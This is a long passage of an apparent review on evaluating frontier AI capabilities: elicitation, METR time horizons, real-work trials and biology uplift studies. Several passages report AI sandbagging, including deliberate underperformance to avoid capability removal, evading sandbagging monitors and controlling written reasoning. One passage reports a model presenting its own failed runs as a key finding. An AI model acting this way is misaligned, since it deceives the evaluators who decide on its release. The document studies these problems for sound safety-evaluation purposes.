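*The Elicitation Game* tested three ways to elicit hidden abilities: prompting, steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning (further training on examples). The researchers used ordinary password-locked models and harder ones made by circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity a model needs for a good answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only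 fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

Fine-tuning probably did best because it penalises the bad answers that the lock produces, which weakens the lock. Prompting works only when the lock fails on that particular input, and it leaves the lock in place for the next question. Writing code takes many correct steps in a row, which may be why a prompt that worked on four-option multiple-choice questions did not produce working programs.

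Researchers at AISI and two other organisations then tested whether people could find the hidden abilities without being told where they were. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify them. Using prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. After it was allowed to train the models, it got two right. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This ambiguity matters less for a release decision, because testers mainly need the higher score and can work out its cause later.

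Training on other tasks, where the models were already doing their best, did not restore the hidden performance. This is less encouraging than the earlier finding by Greenblatt and colleagues that unlocking spreads from one kind of problem to another. The difference may be that they trained on problems that were also locked, so the training could undo the locking. If so, testers would need examples of the task on which a model is holding back, and training on short laboratory questions that it answers honestly would do little to restore its performance on a long project.

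Another approach is to examine and alter the model's internal components. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared four models when told to answer correctly and when given a reason to answer wrongly. They identified the components, called attention heads, whose links to related heads weakened most when the models had a reason to answer wrongly. Switching those heads off recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random ones, and lowered accuracy under honest conditions by at most 1.25 percentage points. The method needs an honest condition for comparison, which a tester who suspects a model of hiding an ability may not have.

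In all these experiments, somebody hid the abilities artificially. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what better tools or scaffolds would add.

### When there are no examples to train on

Nobody can write fine-tuning examples for abilities beyond human level. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by training their locked models on the work of a weaker model. The locked models ended up better than the weaker model but still short of their hidden ability. A tester who uses mediocre examples may therefore see a real improvement and wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

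If people can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training rewards the better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance this way when the examples they started from were good enough. The method can only reward successes that the model sometimes produces. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at a ten-minute task, 10,000 attempts take about 70 days of running time, which a developer can spread over many machines and finish in hours. For a month-long task, the same number of attempts takes more than 800 years, and even with unlimited machines the first results take a month to arrive. If the task includes laboratory work, the developer can't run the attempts in bulk.

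Testers could train the model on shorter pieces of a long project, but people have few complete records of the projects that worry them most, and they may not know which pieces matter. Ordinary long projects in science or engineering would supply better examples, but it is unclear whether training on them would bring out the same skill in a weapons project.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

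The remaining cause is the model's own behaviour. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and evaluation awareness is when it recognises that it is being tested. A model can be aware of a test and still try its hardest, as people do in exams, so awareness is a problem only if the model also has a reason to hold back.

Models now commonly show awareness of being tested, at least in tests of how they behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation built from about 54,000 real coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41% at one high setting for reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under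 those conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

These rates cover only what models write down, and even that is hard to measure consistently. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's blog post on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found the model voiced awareness of being tested more often than the preceding models did. One of Anthropic's automated auditing tools showed the opposite, but Anthropic believed the tool was wrong.

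There is much less evidence of sandbagging that nobody asked for. In 2025 Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in a test to avoid having its capabilities removed, in scenarios where that served a long-term goal. OpenAI told Astra to underperform and found that it could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch sandbagging. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but is not evidence that it does so in ordinary tests. Training could also accidentally teach a model to underperform. Taylor and colleagues mention training that removes open refusals but leaves the model giving worse answers without saying so, which would affect the helpful-only versions that developers rely on.

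Even a modest chance of sandbagging greatly weakens the evidence from a failed test. Suppose a test reveals a real ability 90% of the time when the model tries. A failure then divides the odds that the model has the ability by ten. But if there is a 30% chance that a model with the ability would hold back, it fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and a failure divides the odds by only 2.7. Repeating the test hardly helps, because a model that holds back once will probably do so again. If it always does, the odds never fall by more than a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many tests the model fails.

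Testers therefore gain more from evidence against sandbagging than from further runs. The best evidence would be that the model doesn't improve after training on a few correct examples of the task. If this training would remove nine-tenths of the sandbagging, the 30% chance of sandbagging falls to 3%, and a failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by about eight. Testers could also compare the result with harmless tasks that need the same skills, since a model that writes excellent software but fails at the simplest exploit may be sandbagging. Models that secretly underperform, like those in Taylor and colleagues' game, would also be useful as positive controls.

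Developers also read the model's reasoning for signs that it is sandbagging, or deliberately holding back. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, used a model to check 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag regularly without ever mentioning it. thezvi doubts that this will last, and OpenAI's measurements support the doubt. Astra followed OpenAI's instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, in 61% of medium-length cases, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As models gain more control over their written reasoning, a transcript with no signs of sandbagging becomes weaker evidence that they aren't holding back.

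### Do newer models need less elicitation?

Developers now train models to use tools and work through long tasks, which models once needed scaffolds to do. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart suggested that it might therefore be easier to elicit capabilities from future models, though they called this prediction very uncertain. If they were right, the large gap that Naptime exposed may be limited to a period when testers were asking chatbots to act as agents.

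Some later evidence is consistent with this. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for every model in their main experiment, and the newer models generally did better. On four of six benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A tester with a simple set-up and a moderate budget will therefore see successes that would once have taken more effort.

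AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones, so the gap between results with little computing time and results with a lot is widening. It also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A new model may need a different set-up for some of those tasks, though chance or a real loss of ability could also explain the worse results.

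Testers probably need less ingenuity than in 2024 to get good work out of a model on digital tasks, but much more computing time. These studies don't settle how much scaffolds still matter, because they did not compare a plain scaffold with the best available one across several generations of models at equal budgets. That experiment would take fairly little computing time for tasks that take a person an hour, but AISI estimates that week-long tasks would need billions of tokens per attempt.

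## Why are tasks that take people weeks or months so hard to use as tests?

A long test takes human work as well as computing time. Someone has to write the task, check that a person can complete it, measure how long that takes, and decide what counts as success. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to do this for AI agents, and METR has found each step harder as tasks have grown longer.

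### How METR calculates a time horizon

To compare tasks that take anything from a second to several days, METR measured them all by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, and finds that expert time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

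To get those times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

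Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever the slope. The larger b is, the faster the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

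The horizon measures difficulty, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for 16 hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. METR considers a task long only if people can't easily split it up this way.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a task therefore adds much less information than running a new one.

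### A month-long task under two slopes

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and a developer wants to know its chance of completing a task that would take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work. The formula's answer depends heavily on the slope.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, b = 0.6 | Chance of success, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 70% | 80% |
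| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% | 9% |
| 1,000 hours (about six months) | 8% | 2% |

The two curves stay within about ten percentage points of each other on tasks of up to 16 hours. At 160 hours the shallower curve gives more than twice the chance of success that the steeper one does, and at 1,000 hours almost five times. The formula is nearly useless at much lower success rates, which may matter to someone who can try repeatedly. With the steeper slope, this model would succeed 1% of the time on tasks of about 1,600 hours. With the shallower one, the same success rate corresponds to tasks of 34,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work.

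Both slopes are realistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. METR then changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only raise the model's success rate, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, so the implied slope rose to close to 1.

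The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. A model's predicted chance of completing a month-long project therefore depends partly on how often it fails tasks that take people a few minutes.

METR also tried other curves, and its estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The curve that best predicted results on held-out task families used the same slope for every model, which suggests there is too little data to estimate a slope for each. A shared slope would make the extrapolation more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours, so both numbers in the 160-hour row are extrapolations. A month-long project may also contain difficulties that no one-day task has,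 such as finding out in the fourth week that a decision made in the first was wrong.

### How the suite ran out

METR's measurements first became less reliable at the upper end of their range. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR's larger task suite of January 2026 reduced the top of that model's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26.

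Within weeks, Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted that suite. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its time horizon, and the top of that range is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this much too low.

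There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects the noise in a small suite. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related problem. In 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

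METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, a 20-hour horizon may fit the results about as well as a 60-hour one. The lower bound of a wide interval still supports a claim that the model can do at least that much, but a developer needs the upper bound to rule out that the model can complete a month-long project.

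### The longer suite of November 2026

TH2 is the longer suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in METR's 20 November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

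METR's original trend, for models from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. Progress seems to have sped up since then, but the choice of tasks also affects the estimate. In January, switching from the first task suite to the second shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates covered mostly the same models. A change in tasks could also explain some of the further drop to 3.6 months.

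Faisal reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. METR compared similar estimates for its earlier tasks with real times it obtained later, and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. If TH2's estimates are about as accurate, a task that METR lists at 40 hours, or one working week, could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Errors in different tasks partly cancel out, unless the estimators tend to err in the same direction.

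The models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the results from the evaluation-design task useful, yet Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on it, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people on a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

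The difference probably comes partly from training, because developers can apply reinforcement learning more easily where a program can check each answer. The long horizons are therefore better evidence of a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, which has many steps that a program can check, than of its ability to choose a research direction.

### What a month-long suite would cost

Having three people attempt each of ten 160-hour tasks would take 4,800 paid hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, this would cost $480,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks and writing the scoring. If half the attempts fail, getting three successful completion times for each task would take about twice as many hours. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a nonprofit would find it harder. Even if everyone worked at the same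 time, the attempts would take at least a month.

The result would still be imprecise. If a model passed five of the ten tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from 19% to 81%. If it failed all ten, the interval would run from 0% to 31%. More attempts at the same ten tasks would not narrow these intervals much, because a model tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. METR's suite of about 230 tasks contains only about 80 families, so even that suite has far fewer independent tests than tasks.

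The suite would also become outdated quickly. At the current doubling time, models' horizons quadruple in about seven months, and commissioning, timing and checking ten month-long tasks could easily take that long.

Some of METR's expert participants failed their tasks. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* says they gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. Participants earned extra for speed or success, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that they could drop tasks on which they were making no progress and had an incentive to do so.

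METR's average completion times leave out people who don't finish. Suppose six people start a task. Two finish, in six and seven hours, and the other four are still working at the eight-hour limit. METR would record about six and a half hours, even though most of the group needed more than eight. People have far more reasons to quit during a month-long task, such as a better job offer, so this problem would probably be worse in a suite of longer tasks.

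Faults in month-long tasks take a long time to find, because testers find them by watching people and models attempt the task, and each attempt by a person takes a month. When METR revised its first suite of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily get the score without doing the work. Two faulty tasks in a suite of ten could keep every model from scoring above 80%, and testers might mistake this for a limit of the models.

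METR built its main suite from self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and most long projects don't take that form. One of the original paper's main authors, replying to critics for METR, points out that most months-long tasks people do require collaboration. None of METR's tasks at the time included repeated exchanges with a person, so it was unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace an employee who gets a manager's feedback or that it could do the whole job alone. That distinction would matter a great deal for a weapons project, since a model that needs an expert's correction every week is much less useful to an amateur.

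Automatic scoring also tends to make tasks easier for models than real work. Developers can train models on anything that a program can grade, as METR's author observes, so a gradable task will overstate real ability unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. People could grade month-long projects by hand, but their time would add to the cost, and they may disagree about work that has no right answer.

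### How far the existing numbers can be trusted

Critics have questioned nearly every step of METR's method, though not all of them think its numbers are too high. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. Including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

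METR had already acknowledged that counting failed attempts would raise its estimates of how long tasks take. It explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so a failed five-hour attempt is weak evidence that the task takes more than five hours. This is a fair reason to discount some failures, but leaving them all out assumes that none reflected difficulty.

Noise in the human times probably has the opposite effect for the best models, making their time horizons look too long. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some shorter ones whose length somebody overestimated, so a model that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Nobody has shown how these two errors combine on the newest and longest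 tasks.

The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would still distort it. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and asked METR for the data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. METR fits a straight line, which treats the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes as the same step in difficulty as the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the first step was much smaller than the second.

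METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so models crossed the flat stretch somewhere between the two. Their horizons could grow quickly there without much gain in ability. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive but does not explain the growth since, because the relationship is close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take weeks might include another flat stretch, or a steep one, and data from shorter tasks can't show whether they do.

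The choice of statistical model matters even more beyond the measured range. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the same results. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely, which is a problem for using the trend as a warning.

Critics also object that the tasks are unrealistic. *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, is the harshest version of this criticism. It calls the research flawed and argues that people overinterpret even the more modest figures for 80% success. METR agrees with much of the criticism of its tasks, which are "cleaner" than most paid work. The people it timed also knew no more about the project than a new employee would. Horizons reportedly differ widely between fields too, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a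 computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite objection, that METR's standard is too strict on long tasks. METR sets a model's horizon at the task length where its success rate falls to 50%, but the people METR tested also failed more often on long tasks. If only a third of experts finish a task, a model that finishes it 40% of the time has outperformed them, yet the task still counts as beyond the model's horizon. The post compares models with people's actual success rates and estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that models will reach human-level horizons in about 2026 or 2027. METR has given those success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. Horizon estimates therefore depend heavily on the comparison group, and a group that mostly quit is a weak standard.

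METR's author still stands by the slope of the long-run trend and says the exact horizon of any one model was never the important number. That defence works for the paper's original purpose of measuring how fast AI is improving. But a developer who must decide whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold needs that model's horizon, which is the number METR considers least reliable.

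### Evidence from real work

AI companies can also measure how often their agents succeed at tasks their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models can complete METR tasks that would take a person about a working week.

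In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons on real work with estimates he derives from METR's chart, both at 80% success. The horizons on real work, in figures that Faisal quotes, are 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google. The estimates from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours.

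Those multiples are less reliable than they look. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models in question, so he converted their scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. He lists other objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. That could matter a lot, because if more than a fifth of all requests are impossible as written, no model can reach 80% at any task length. An employee who knows the code also needs fewer hours than the newcomers METR timed, so the two sets of task lengths are not directly comparable. These objections probably account for part of the gap, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on real assignments than on METR's easier-to-check tasks.

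The research group Epoch AI has run a more careful trial. It gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by hand, by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the first round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On average their work met 65% of the requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of it.

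One failure shows why grading by hand is worth the effort. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed the result. In a project that lasts months, an error like this could misdirect all the work that follows.

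In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the trial in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A developer relying only on Epoch's capability index would have missed that difference, because the two models are roughly level on it.

Epoch's result partly reflects how it chose the tasks. It had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now automates part of that step. If testers remove each task as models master it, the remaining suite will always consist of tasks that models fail. The trial also tests whether a model can replace an employee without any correction, which is a higher bar than helping somebody with a dangerous project. Work that is 82% right may be very useful to a person who can spot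 the errors. To learn how AI affects a whole company, testers need other evidence, such as the internal records METR saw in its inquiry at Anthropic.

### Open problems as evidence of ability

Some of the strongest evidence about long tasks came from problems that nobody had set as a test. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. It said that any method for solving 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published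 its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

This problem could not be placed on METR's scale because no person had solved it, so it has no human completion time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The programs were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

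Each of these successes sets a lower bound on what AI systems can do that no benchmark had established. The refutation shows that at least one AI system can settle a question that specialists had failed to. A developer who cited models' failure on METR's evaluation-design task as evidence that they cannot do original research would have to explain the refutation.

These successes can't be used to calculate a success rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many others the models attempted. The announcement would read the same whether a model had solved one famous problem out of ten or one out of ten thousand. The problems are also unrepresentative, because a computer can check a proof quickly, which lets a developer run thousands of attempts and discard the failures, using only computing time. There is no similarly quick way to check the work in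 a weapons project.

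## What do controlled trials with people add, and why do they come late?

A model's advice affects a weapons project only through what people manage to do with it. In an uplift trial, researchers choose at random who may use a model, then have everyone do the work. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads skill and motivation about evenly between them, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the model.

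Researchers measure uplift by comparing the share of participants who succeed with the model, p₁, with the share who succeed without it, p₀. They report either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀. A rise from 1% to 3% is a threefold uplift but a difference of two percentage points, so readers need to see both rates.

A model's score predicts neither figure. A model that answers 90% of biology questions correctly gives people no uplift if they could have found the same answers on the web or don't know what to ask. They may also fail to notice its wrong answers, or lack the skill to act on the right ones. A trial captures all of this, so it reflects the risk of misuse more closely than a score does. But researchers can't recruit real attackers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026),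 reports that researchers have to use stand-ins such as students, whose motives differ from an attacker's.

The result also depends on which tools the comparison group is allowed to use. Many people now use AI tools every day, so a group without them is less and less realistic. If the comparison group gets last year's model instead, each trial measures only the latest improvement, and a series of trials can miss a large total gain. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. Five successive models that each raised success by 30% would together multiply it by 3.7, though no single trial would look alarming.

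### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

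Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The table combines figures from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

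| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On the main outcome, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher success rate.

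The team planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. The result does not rule out that ratio, but it does rule out a 40% success rate with models, since 4 of the 77 people who had them succeeded and the 95% upper limit is about 13%. Mid-2025 models evidently did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks, though they may have doubled a small success rate.

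So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter 0.5% level for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 540 per group. The stricter level protects against false alarms, but missing a real uplift is the more dangerous error in a release decision, so the interval is more useful to a developer than a result of "not significant".

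Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helps at all. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It does fit the participants' partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with AI models completed the step than of the group without.

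The conditions differed from a real project in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The laboratory was ready to use, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they couldn't study between sessions and had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined group with months to practise would probably get more from the same models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

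*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models to see why the models had helped so little. On the cloning task, participants had to choose materials and a method before any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded, which gives a success rate of 41% at the hands-on stage, compared with the 21% that the original count implied.

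The people who chose correctly may already have been more able, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. Still, the finding weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill will keep novices from succeeding however good models become. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

### Experienced developers and their mistaken beliefs

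Trials can also measure whether AI speeds up skilled work, which matters for the acceleration of AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers randomised tasks instead of people, so they could compare each developer's work with and without AI and learn something from only 16 participants.

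Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds them up.

The slowdown applies to developers working on large projects that they knew very well and that had high standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues say the result is consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers also used tools from February to June 2025, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

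### Why the developer trial stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

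More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts four of them to two hours each but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 32 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speed-up. The bias would grow as the tools improve, because developers would lose more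 time by working without them.

Measuring time also became harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily report how long a task had taken. Others chose different kinds of task or wrote more documentation and tests when they had AI, and measuring hours per task doesn't capture those changes.

Biology trials could run into similar problems as people come to rely on AI. Participants without a model have a reason to cheat, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that they may use commercial AI tools after hours. In Active Site's trial, which blocked AI tools on the devices it supplied, only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using them. It is harder to prevent AI use in a trial that lets people work at home for months, as a real group would.

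### How far the results lag

Even a trial without these problems describes models that newer ones have overtaken. If an ability doubles every d months and a study takes m months, the best models at the end are ahead of the ones in the study by a factor of

2^(m/d)

If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, then by the end of a six-month study the newest models can complete tasks about 3.2 times (2^(6/3.6)) as long as the models in the study can. The table also uses METR's earlier doubling time of about seven months.

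| Time from choosing the models to the result | Gap if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

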